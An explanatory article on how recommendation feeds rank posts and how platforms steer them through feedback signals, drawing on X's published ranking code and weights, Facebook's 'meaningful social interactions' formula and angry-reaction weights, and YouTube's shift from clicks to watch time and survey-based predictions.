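# Controlling a recommendation algorithm through its feedback signals

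## How a feed ranks posts and where a platform can intervene

A recommendation algorithm is the software that decides which posts, videos or products an online service shows to each user, and in what order. Many social platforms used to put the newest post first. Most large ones now sort mainly by a prediction of what the user will do with each post, and Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, name Facebook, LinkedIn, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit among those that switched. (The paper grew out of a one-day workshop of eighteen people from platforms and research institutions, so some of its claims rest on public experiments and others on the participants' word.)

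Ranking posts by predicted engagement keeps people on the site. Engagement here means anything a user does with an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or watching. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed, and over the following three months those users spent on average 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the comparison group in such experiments has the full production feed, which differs in other ways too, so the whole effect can't be attributed to predicted engagement.

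The recommender is the whole system that picks and orders posts. It includes the ranking model, a neural network that has learned from past behaviour to estimate how a given user will respond to a given post. Nobody wrote the network's rules, and even the platform's engineers can't read them from the trained network. But the engineers can choose what the network learns to predict, how much each prediction counts, and what happens to a post before and after it gets a score.

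X, formerly Twitter, has published enough code for an outsider to follow a request through these steps. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that X's engineers released the code for the "For You" feed, the app's default screen, on 20 January 2026, ten days after the company's owner, Elon Musk, promised the release and monthly updates. An update followed on 15 May and a much larger release on 13 August. SpaceXAI, the AI company whose GitHub account hosts the code, dates the latest change 10 September.

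### One request, step by step

X (2026) describes the sequence in the README, the guide that accompanies the May code. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers their recent actions, such as likes and replies, and the list of accounts they follow.

The next step is retrieval, a quick first pass that cuts all the platform's posts down to a list short enough for the ranking model. X has two main sources for this list. Thunder, a store of recent posts held in memory, supplies posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix, the machine-learning component, supplies posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. In Phoenix, one network turns the user's history into a vector (a list of numbers) and another turns each post into a vector of the same length. Phoenix then keeps the posts whose vectors have the largest dot products with the user's vector. A dot product is calculated by multiplying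 two lists number by number and adding up the results.

The number of posts that survive each step has to come from the August code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the most detailed account of that code, reports a few thousand candidates for one request. It is a blog post whose writer went through the repository with an AI tool, so its figures are weaker evidence than X's own documentation.

The system attaches details to each candidate post, such as its author, text, and the length of any video. Before scoring, it removes duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, paid posts the user can't open, and posts that come from blocked or muted accounts or contain muted keywords. These filters are simple rules, and a post that fails one is excluded regardless of any prediction about it.

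The ranking model, also part of Phoenix, takes the user's history and the remaining candidates. In the May version, it estimates the probability of fifteen user actions for each post. Eleven show interest: liking, replying to, reposting, quoting, clicking on, sharing, or dwelling on the post, viewing its video, expanding its photo, visiting the author's profile, and following the author. Four show dislike: marking the post "not interested", reporting it, muting the author, and blocking the author. By August the list had grown to about sixty, by the blogger's count, and included quantities such as the number of seconds the user will spend looking.

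X adapted the model's code from Grok-1, a language model, but the model doesn't read and assess each post as a chatbot might. It is a transformer, a network that relates the elements of a sequence to one another, and X uses it to relate a candidate post to the user's past actions. (A separate service called Grox classifies posts by their content, for instance as spam.) X also blocks the candidates from influencing one another's predictions, so a post gets the same estimates for a given user and history whatever else is in the batch. This lets X store and reuse scores. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it keeps them for three minutes, which is why a quick refresh often brings back a familiar feed.

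Fifteen probabilities don't yet make an order. The value model, the formula that combines the predictions, turns them into one number:

Final Score = Σ (weight × P(action))

P(action) is the model's estimate of the probability that this user will take the action on this post. X sets each action's weight, and Σ means the system adds up the products for all the actions. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights.

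According to the blogger's reading of the August code, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 4% chance of liking post B and a 3% chance of replying to it. Post A scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and post B scores 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17, so post B ranks higher. If X had set the reply weight at 0.5 as well, the same predictions would have put post A ahead by 0.055 to 0.035. With the reply weight back at 5, a 0.1% chance that the user reports post B would subtract 0.234 from its score and make it negative.

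The final order also depends on adjustments to the sum. The May code lowers the scores of further posts by the same author and adjusts the scores of posts from strangers. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds five adjustments in the August code. The code compresses negative totals, like that of post B in its last state, into a narrow band just above zero, below all other scores. It can raise one little-seen post from an account with fewer than 1,000 followers to about fifteenth or sixteenth place. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from strangers keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from followed accounts. Last, a diversity step weighs each post's score against its similarity to others, so that near-copies don't crowd the list.

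The system selects the 50 highest-scoring posts, then checks whether it may show them. This visibility check drops deleted posts, spam, violence and gore, and another filter removes extra branches of the same conversation. The system selects 50 posts because some will be removed, and 35 reach the user. The August code applies stricter rules to recommended posts from strangers than to posts from accounts the user follows.

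The order changes again when the feed is displayed. The advertising component can move ordinary posts so that ads appear only next to suitable ones. Suggestions of accounts to follow appear in the sixth slot, and a survey about the feed, if there is one, appears in the twelfth.

The platform then logs how the user responds, such as by liking one post and skipping another. These actions join the history that the next request loads, and the platform can train later versions of the model on them. However, users can respond only to posts that the recommender showed them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when a feed ranks by both predicted engagement and some rating of quality, the displayed posts are a poor guide to how engagement and quality are related in general. A low-quality post gets into such a feed only if its predicted engagement is high enough to compensate, so low-quality posts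 with low predicted engagement are missing from the data.

### What X removed and what it withheld

X claims in the README to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. A hand-engineered feature is a quantity that an engineer thinks is relevant and calculates for the model, such as the number of likes a post collected in its first hour. X says its transformer learns relevance from sequences of user actions alone, which simplifies the data pipelines.

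X's claim covers only what goes into the prediction of relevance. The same README lists a dozen filters and two score adjustments around that prediction, all designed by hand, and by August there were more adjustments. The May update also added steps that fetch engagement counts and mutual-follow scores for each candidate, but X doesn't explain there which later stage uses them.

What X withholds has changed over the year. In January outsiders could learn that a reply counted for a post and a block against it, but not by how much. heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* listed three gaps: the weights, the internal parameters of Phoenix (the numbers the network has learned), and the data on which X trained it. Twitter had published its weights in 2023, so the new release was less open in this respect. X (2026) also called the January model code "example code" in the notes to Phoenix, so it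 may differ from the live system. The May release added a small trained model with two transformer layers that anyone can run.

The August release filled the most conspicuous gap. It includes the parameters that weight the different signals, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, which relies on TechCrunch for this. X still withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules because, it says, spammers would use them to evade detection. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code and therefore only a lead, lists other omissions: the live model's learned parameters, the advertising auction, the way X assembles a user's action history, and the real values of several cutoffs, which the published files set to a placeholder value of 9.99.

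An outsider can now calculate a post's score from a set of predictions, but can't obtain the predictions that X's live model makes for a real user. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reported that, before the release, X let external researchers train and run the Phoenix scorer themselves. This is a useful test of whether the code works, but it can't show that a model trained on X's own data behaves like the ones the researchers trained.

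### In what sense the model is opaque

Even if X published everything, including its ranking model's learned parameters, the model would remain opaque in the sense that matters for controlling it. An engineer at X can already break any post's score into its terms and see, for example, that the post ranked first because the model estimated a 3% chance of a reply. But the engineer couldn't explain why the estimate was 3% rather than 1%, even by inspecting every parameter, because it comes from a long series of calculations on learned numbers that nobody gave a meaning.

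Hand-engineered features at least gave the inputs to older models names, though they didn't make those models transparent. Without these features, more of the decision takes place inside the network. Thickstun, a researcher interviewed in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, argued that decisions are moving out of the "understanding of even the internal engineers" as well as out of public view.

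This limits what anyone can settle by reading the code. Critics have accused Musk of raising his own reach and that of accounts close to his views, and under earlier management many conservative users believed that Twitter was restricting theirs. A reader could easily find a line that multiplied one named account's score, if X had published that part of the code, but not a preference that the network had learned from years of clicks. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubted for a similar reason that releasing part of the code would bring clarity, because the Grok model's role in choosing posts was unclear.

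Although the model is opaque, engineers can see its inputs and outputs, and they can run the feed with one part changed and compare the results with those of the unchanged feed. They have to control the model this way unless they use methods that read or edit the network's internals.

### Where a platform can act

Taken in the order of the pipeline, a platform has these openings:

- Before training, it can choose the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict (the training target) and the records from which the model learns.
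- At retrieval, it can change which sources supply candidates and how many posts each source may send.
- Before scoring, it can add or drop a rule that removes posts outright.
- In the value model, it can change a weight or add a new term, for instance a rating of the post's quality.
- After the sum, it can multiply a post's score up or down.
- At the visibility check, it can bar a post from recommendation and still leave it on the platform.
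- On the screen, it can put a label or other context next to the post.
- Alongside the feed, it can give users buttons and settings that change what they see next.
- When it collects responses, it can ask users questions whose answers no click contains.

A new weight takes effect the next time the system computes scores. A new training target takes much longer because it requires training a new model. Retrieval happens before scoring, so changing a weight cannot bring back a post that retrieval missed.

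### Six kinds of signal and four meanings of "maximize"

Most of these interventions need a measurement that the platform can predict, add to the score, or use to judge the result. Cunningham and colleagues sort the available measurements into six kinds.

| Signal | What it measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether a user actively chooses to come back to the platform | Daily or monthly active users, number of sessions |
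| Engagement | What a user does with an item | Click, like, comment, share, watch time |
| Quality score | How good or bad an item is, whoever is viewing it | Ratings for informativeness, toxicity or spam |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer to a question about one specific item | "Is this item worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about the platform as a whole, or about the user's own attitudes | Overall satisfaction |
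| User control | A setting or button that governs future items | Follow, "see less like this", block, mute a term |

The categories are not perfectly distinct. The paper classifies following an author as a user control but also cites it as an example of high-intent engagement. It classifies reports as controls too, even though filing one doesn't necessarily change what that user sees later.

Compared with this scheme, X's May formula looks rather one-sided. All fifteen of its terms are predictions of engagement or of the use of controls, with none for quality scores or survey answers. X judges quality separately, through filters that remove spam or gore.

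The difference matters because the signals come from different people. A small share of users often produces most of the engagement on a platform, and some users press the control buttons far more than others. A platform that ranks by these signals learns most about its busiest users, and people who want to promote a post can fake the signals. A survey yields far fewer answers, but it typically goes to a random sample, so the answers do not come only from the users who click most. A platform can also use a survey to find out what an action leaves unclear. For example, someone who likes a photo of a singer at an awards show may care about the singer, the show or the dress.

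Critics and companies often argue over whether a platform "maximizes engagement", and the phrase can mean four things. It can describe the company goal, the total by which a firm or a team judges itself, such as daily users or revenue. It can describe a holdout goal, which a team typically pursues over six to twelve months. The team measures its progress by comparing users who received its changes with a holdout, a group that stayed on the old system. It can refer to a launch test, an experiment of a week or two that helps decide whether one particular change ships. Or it can refer to the ranking formula, which on every request puts first the posts with the highest weighted predictions. (The paper's own names for the four are topline, holdback, launch and value function objectives.)

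A ranking change can increase activity at first but reduce it in the long run. Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms. After a month, the group was more active by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than users whose formula had kept the quality terms. The results of an ordinary launch test would probably have favored dropping the terms, which would have eventually reduced activity.

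X's published formula belongs to the lowest of the four levels. It shows that the feed ranks a post higher when a reply is likely, and since August it has also shown by how much. It doesn't show which company goal X hoped to serve with that weight, or what tests led to it. Even someone with full access couldn't derive the weight from the goal. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms have no agreed method for estimating which weights would maximize long-term retention. Experiments can cover only a small part of the possible combinations of weights, and in ordinary usage data the effect of the weights is hard to separate from differences between users.

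## Changing how much each predicted action counts

The quickest way to change what a feed favours is to edit a weight in the value model, the weighted sum that turns the ranking model's predictions into a score. The ranking model still gives the same probabilities for the same user and post, and nobody has to gather data or train anything. If the new weight works badly, an engineer can put the old one back.

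The recommendation code that Twitter published on 31 March 2023 didn't include the weights. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who analysed the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explained that Twitter kept them in a separate file because they need frequent adjustment, while the code changes little. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's CSMaP, reports that, at face value, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm*, a 2026 newsletter post, gives two more of the 2023 values, roughly −369 for a report and 75 for a reply that the author then engages with.

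Twitter had already changed the file once by the time Narayanan wrote about it. Musk had pledged to keep the published weights current, but Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reported in January 2026 that X never updated the code. So until the August 2026 release, outsiders were working with weights that X had probably stopped using in the live feed long before.

The newer weights have also changed. In the August code, copying a post's link counted as much as 40 likes, as Antipov (2026) pointed out in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. According to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by a user who reads each release with an AI model, X has since changed the weight for "not interested" four times, from −43.2 to −55.72. Mick now finds a like at 0.708, up from 0.5 in August according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. If both readings of the code are right, the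 penalty has become slightly milder relative to a like, even though its own weight is larger, because a "not interested" used to cancel about 86 likes and now cancels about 79. Multiplying every weight by the same number would leave the weighted sums in the same order, so a single weight means little without the others.

A weight applies to a predicted action, so a post on X doesn't gain five points each time somebody replies to it. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the reach. The effect on reach depends on the user, the post and how people respond once they see it, and only the company could measure it.

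### Why the best weights are hard to find

A platform can test only a small fraction of the possible formulas to find the weights that keep the most users coming back over the long run. With fifteen predicted actions and three possible values for each weight, there are more than 14 million formulas. Each test requires showing a formula's results to a large group of users and waiting a long time to count who returns. In the Facebook experiment with fewer quality terms, the result after two years was the opposite of the result after one month. Cunningham and colleagues add that the full formula often has hundreds of further terms, or weights that vary with the context.

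The alternative is to analyze logs of ordinary use, which cover far more people and give more precise estimates but are prone to bias. Suppose people who comment a lot also return a lot. Commenting may have brought them back, or they may simply be keen users with many friends on the site, who would have returned anyway. The same person may also comment more on a free evening than during a lunch break. An analyst can compare users who look alike in the data, but can't correct for unrecorded differences. If the platform raises the weight on comments because of this correlation, it may fill the feed with posts that provoke replies without gaining any extra visits.

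Engineers rely on rules of thumb instead. Participants in the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper said that active engagement tends to matter more for retention: a long comment more than a short one, a bookmark or a new follow more than a passing click, and a reaction emoji more than a like. Facebook acted on a similar idea in 2017, and its internal records document the results.

### Facebook's formula for "meaningful social interactions"

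Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's weights comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to US authorities in 2021. Journalists from several outlets then obtained them.

In 2016, Facebook added five reactions to the like button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 Facebook counted each of them as five likes. Facebook reasoned that a reaction took an extra step and so signalled a stronger impression. It also tended to give high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt. In public it said that reactions counted "a little more than likes". One employee asked at the time whether the change would give the feed a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to a screenshot of the exchange in Nieman Lab (2021).

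People on Facebook were commenting, liking and resharing less, and the number of original personal posts had been falling for years. In late 2017, the company decided to rank the News Feed, its main feed, for what it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Its staff built the first version in just over a month, according to an internal note of 21 December 2017 cited in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The note's writers asked how they could use "rigorous research and science" to set the weights in so little time.

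Facebook used two kinds of evidence to decide how much each action should count, and otherwise relied on trial and error and judgement. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Facebook also looked at experiments in which some posts received a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many additional posts people would write. These experiments measured the effect on original posts, which the company wanted to increase, but couldn't establish whether a formula based on them would keep users on the site.

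The scale for the first half of 2018 came out as follows.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

(*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Hagey and Horwitz, gives the invitation reply 5 or 30 points, depending on whether it was significant.) A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger therefore earned 9 points, as much as nine likes before any multiplier. Facebook couldn't have learned about this problem from the survey. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that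 the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

Facebook arranged the feed to produce more points and also used the points to measure its own success, so a feed full of arguments would look like progress.

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had run three tests at different strengths before the launch in January 2018, and that MSI was no "sea change" because ranking already took likes, comments and shares into account. The formula worked at first by the company's main measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted, but a November 2019 research note that Metz saw lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the gains.

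The benefits varied by place and didn't last. In April 2018 Facebook found that the formula was reducing its daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it was mixing in more video in eleven countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased visits. Even if Facebook had estimated the best weights perfectly in January 2018, they would have been wrong for India within months and out of date elsewhere within about a year.

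### BuzzFeed's complaint

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the new ranking favoured divisive posts. His example was BuzzFeed's "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with one another about race. News videos and articles about animals or self-care were not reaching many people. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

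BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's researchers took the complaint seriously and found support for it. In November 2018 one of them reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks on the link when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true of thirteen other popular publishers and domains. This was a correlation, and a link on an upsetting subject might attract both clicks and angry comments however Facebook ranked posts. But it did show that a publisher had something to gain from provoking people. Data scientists cited Peretti's complaint in a memo that described "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news".

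Hagey and Horwitz quote no direct reply from Facebook to Peretti, but Facebook responded to the general charge in 2021. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find some way to exploit any optimization and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and said that partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. Stone's point about history doesn't contradict Peretti's complaint, which was about what publishers gained by posting. Political parties described the same incentive to Facebook's researchers, and one party in Poland estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

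### The angry reaction, from five points to zero

In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction from five likes to four. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* says that only "angry" lost a point, but Merrill and Oremus report that all the reactions still had equal weights. Techdirt is right that Facebook never gave anger a special bonus, although the *Washington Post*'s headline could leave that impression. Facebook's mistake was to give five different emotions the same weight because it assumed that any strong response was a good sign.

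In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news and false health claims. This doesn't show how much of those posts' reach came from the weight on angry reactions. Angry reactions were also rare, at 429 million a week against 63 billion likes, according to a document from 2020. Even at five points each, they would have added up to only about 3% of the points from likes. But they clustered on certain posts, where a large weight could decide the ranking.

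Users may also have sent a signal they didn't intend. Mark Zuckerberg once encouraged people to use the angry reaction to show dislike, although doing so led Facebook to show similar content more often. Reactions also meant different things in different countries. An employee wrote in December 2019 that people in Myanmar took "haha" on a serious post as an insult. At the time, "haha" still had the same weight as "love".

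From July 2019, staff circulated proposals to count some reactions the same as a like or not at all. The candidates were "angry", "wow" and "haha", which all appeared more often on toxic posts and misinformation. A later version would have kept "love" and "sad" at a weight of four. Applying different weights was technically easy, and one employee thought it would raise fewer policy concerns than detecting toxic comments. Facebook dropped the plan for a worldwide change at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that the company had taken the cautious option by choosing not to distinguish between emotions.

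In 2020, after further research showed that people disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, even from friends, Facebook reduced the weight of all reactions to 1.5 likes. In September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. The final options for "angry" were 0 and 0.5, and according to the July proposal, the team asked the communications department which would be more "externally defendable".

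After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, and were as active on the site as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there was no trade-off. Their evidence is an internal finding without published effect sizes, and Facebook changed other weights and stopped counting some comments in the same round, so the cut may not explain all of the improvement. The result is still evidence against the fear that had delayed the change, that people would use the site less if the formula stopped counting a popular type of engagement.

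### When another action carries the same provocation

An invented example shows why removing one weight only sometimes works. Suppose the model predicts that, for one user, post A has a 10% chance of a like, 0.2% of an angry reaction and 1% of a comment. Post B, which is more provocative, has a 3% chance of a like, 3% of an angry reaction and 2% of a comment.

With weights of 1 for a like, 5 for an angry reaction and 5 for a comment, the scores are:

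A = (1 × 0.10) + (5 × 0.002) + (5 × 0.01) = 0.16

B = (1 × 0.03) + (5 × 0.03) + (5 × 0.02) = 0.28

Other weights give other results from the same predictions.

| Like | Angry | Comment | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.28 | B |
| 1 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.153 | 0.175 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.13 | A |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 0.26 | 0.48 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.33 | B |

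With the comment weight at 5, setting the angry reaction's weight to zero ranks post A first. Lowering it to 1.5 isn't enough, because the two posts tie at about 0.71. A series of small cuts can therefore leave the order of two posts unchanged until one cut takes the weight below their tie point.

When a comment has a weight of 15, setting the weight of anger to zero narrows B's lead but leaves B first. The people B annoys also write comments, so the formula still counts the provocation through their comments. With anger at zero, B wins whenever a comment has a weight above 7. Facebook's 2018 scale gave a significant comment a weight of 30, so B would have led by 0.63 to 0.40.

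The platform could also lower the weight on comments, but this would push down posts about a new baby, on which friends write long congratulations. The formula has only one term for comments, which counts quarrels and good wishes alike. One way to avoid this problem is to use different weights for different kinds of posts, as Facebook did for politics.

### Political posts since 2020

Facebook's formula boosted posts that it expected people to share or comment on as the posts passed down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then proposed extending it. She later wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the extension but wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff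 with MSI impact", meaning the points that the formula was built to produce.

In February 2021 Facebook began tests to reduce political content in the feed. In an August update to the company post *Political Content in Feeds*, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) reported that the tests would put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post, and more on how likely they were to give negative feedback. Internally, the change went further. Cunningham and colleagues quote a statement, published by the *Wall Street Journal* in 2023, that Facebook had removed "all weight" it gave to predicted comments and shares when ranking such posts. In the example above, a platform that did this and left anger at zero would rank post A ahead, 0.10 to 0.03.

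In May 2022, Facebook announced that people surveyed after experiencing the change said they saw less of the content they didn't find valuable. In July it applied the change worldwide and called it an effective way to reduce political content. Showing less political content is a weak test of success, since the remaining posts could be no better than before.

Other evidence suggests that they weren't always better. The *Journal*'s investigation, as quoted by Social Media Today, found that high-quality news publishers lost more views than outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. These effects came from the whole effort to mute politics, which also included a harsher demotion of sensitive topics. An internal analysis judged that demotion to have a "high and inefficient cost", according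 to The Washington Times (2023). Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the damage came from removing the comment and share weights, but removing them from every political post would affect careful reports as well as provocative posts.

Separate weights for politics also require a system that recognises political posts. In April 2023 Facebook said it was using a post's comments to help decide whether the post was political. It also said political content made up less than 3% of what people saw, so the special weights applied to a small part of the feed.

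Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, later restricted politics in other ways. In 2024 it limited political recommendations on Instagram and Threads unless users switched the limit off. KQED's *How to Opt Out of Meta's Political Content Limit* reported this as an extension of the existing approach. Meta reversed course in January 2025. Its *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, says Meta will treat political posts more like other content and may recommend them from accounts that people don't follow, with settings for those who want more or less. It doesn't specify whether predicted comments and shares count for political posts again. *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* argued that the change to the algorithm was the least clear of those Meta announced in January 2025, and probably the most consequential.

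### When to change a weight

Changing a weight makes the most sense when the model already predicts an action that separates the posts a platform wants from those it doesn't, and when no other heavily weighted action tends to accompany it. Engineers can check the second condition before launch by recalculating the scores from stored predictions, as in the example. If the same posts stay on top, a smaller weight on that action won't help. The recalculation can't show how people will respond to the new order, so engineers still need to test the change on real users.

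Another good reason to change the weights is that it can be done quickly. Facebook had allowed the weight on live video to reach 600 times its normal level, which, according to an internal document, caused the "ultra-rapid virality" of several poor videos. Immediately after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the company capped the weight at 60.

Changing the weights can only shift emphasis among the actions the model already predicts, such as likes and comments. If a platform cares whether users felt their time was well spent, but no prediction measures that, reweighting can't add that information.

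A change can improve the measure it most directly affects and still fail. Angry reactions may fall after a platform sets their weight to zero, even if posts like B still rank at the top of the feed because of their comments. The platform has to count the unwanted posts, using a rating that doesn't depend on reactions. It should also check the results by country, because a worldwide average could have hidden the loss of users in India.

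When a weight is too high, engagement may rise while people's opinion of the feed gets worse. In Facebook's surveys in the summer of 2018, for example, many users said that the quality of their feeds had declined. Another symptom is a flood of low-effort versions of the action. Until the changes of 2020, a comment of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed.

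## Training the model on viewing time and surveys instead of clicks

A platform that wants to rank by something its model does not already predict has to train the model on a new target. YouTube did this in 2012, when it stopped recommending the videos users were most likely to click on and began recommending those they were likely to keep watching.

### YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

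When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, his team's top priority was views, and it trained the system to maximize clicks. Views soared, but users often switched from one video to the next without finishing any, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), which draws on an interview with Goodrow. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and get a video of a man in his living room talking about the fight. If the frustrated user then clicked through several more videos like this, the system counted each click as a success.

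On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compares clicks to the twenty television shows a person flips past, and watch time to the shows they watch to the end. Views fell by about 20% in one day. Some creators called to say the site must be broken, and one complained about having to go back to work to pay the mortgage.

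The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) explains how a later version of the system learned to predict watch time. Each time YouTube shows a video, it records whether the user clicked and, if so, how many seconds they watched. In training, a click counts in proportion to those seconds, while a video the user ignored counts once. The odds the model learns are then close to the average number of seconds a user will watch each time the video appears.

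| | Misleading clip | Match highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Seconds watched per click | 10 | 200 |
| Clicks ÷ times ignored | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Total seconds ÷ times ignored | 1.11 | 8.33 |
| Actual seconds per showing | 1 | 8 |

A model trained on clicks ranks the misleading clip first. Weighting each click by the seconds watched puts the highlights well ahead. The learned odds are then close to the true average seconds watched per impression, because most people ignore most videos.

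There is little public evidence that the change kept people coming back. Cunningham and colleagues report a long-term increase in retention, citing Goodrow's post *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), but the post gives only the 20% fall in views and no figure for retention. Goodrow told Business Insider that just as many people visited the site as before and that watch time rose significantly. In a 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube also claimed an immediate and lasting rise in viewing time. None of these accounts includes a comparison with users who kept the old system.

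Creators soon tried to exploit the new target. Some made their videos shorter so that more viewers would finish them, and others made them longer to collect more viewing time. YouTube told both groups that this could backfire, because the company was optimizing for a video's contribution to the whole viewing session.

A more serious problem was that people may spend a long time on videos they don't value. When YouTube was developing a new measure, "quality watch time", Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. Goodrow admitted in 2021 that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and a model trained on watch time would count those hours as a success.

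### X's models for reading time

In October 2026 Musk announced two new models for X's feed. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes one as a ranking model that better predicts how long someone will spend viewing a post, and the other as a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read from beginning to end. X's August code already estimated how many seconds a user would spend looking at a post. The retrieval model may be the bigger change, because the ranking model can only order the posts that retrieval supplies.

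Training a model on whether readers finish a post can produce different rankings from training it on how long they view the post. Suppose 90% of readers finish a one-line joke, which takes them three seconds, while only 15% finish a long thread that holds the average reader for 40 seconds. A model trained on finished posts would rank the joke higher, while one trained on viewing time would rank the thread higher. X hasn't published enough for anyone to work out how a post's length will affect its chances of being recommended.

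X also hasn't disclosed how much the new predictions count relative to likes, replies and reposts, or whether all users have the new models yet, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out. Musk shared a chart of the total seconds people spend on X and claimed exponential growth, but nobody has independently verified the figures or shown that the new models contributed to them. Even if they did, the chart would only show more viewing time, which is what X trained the models to find. It wouldn't show that the posts were more useful, because a heated argument can hold a reader for as long as a useful explanation. The European Commission has demanded that TikTok stop using viewing time.

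### From a few answers to a prediction for everyone

A platform can also ask people what they think of an item and train a model on their answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that five of the seven platforms at their workshop already did this.

First, the platform asks a small random sample of users a question about one item. YouTube asks people to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and asks those who give a low or high rating why. It counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

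Second, the platform trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, by YouTube engineers Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019), describes such a system, which predicts survey responses as well as engagement. Because the system has to serve several competing objectives at once, its predictions share a set of smaller networks, and each prediction has its own gate that controls how much it draws on each network. YouTube holds back some of the survey answers from training and uses them to check the model.

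Third, the platform adds the predicted answer to the value model, where it gets a weight like any other prediction.

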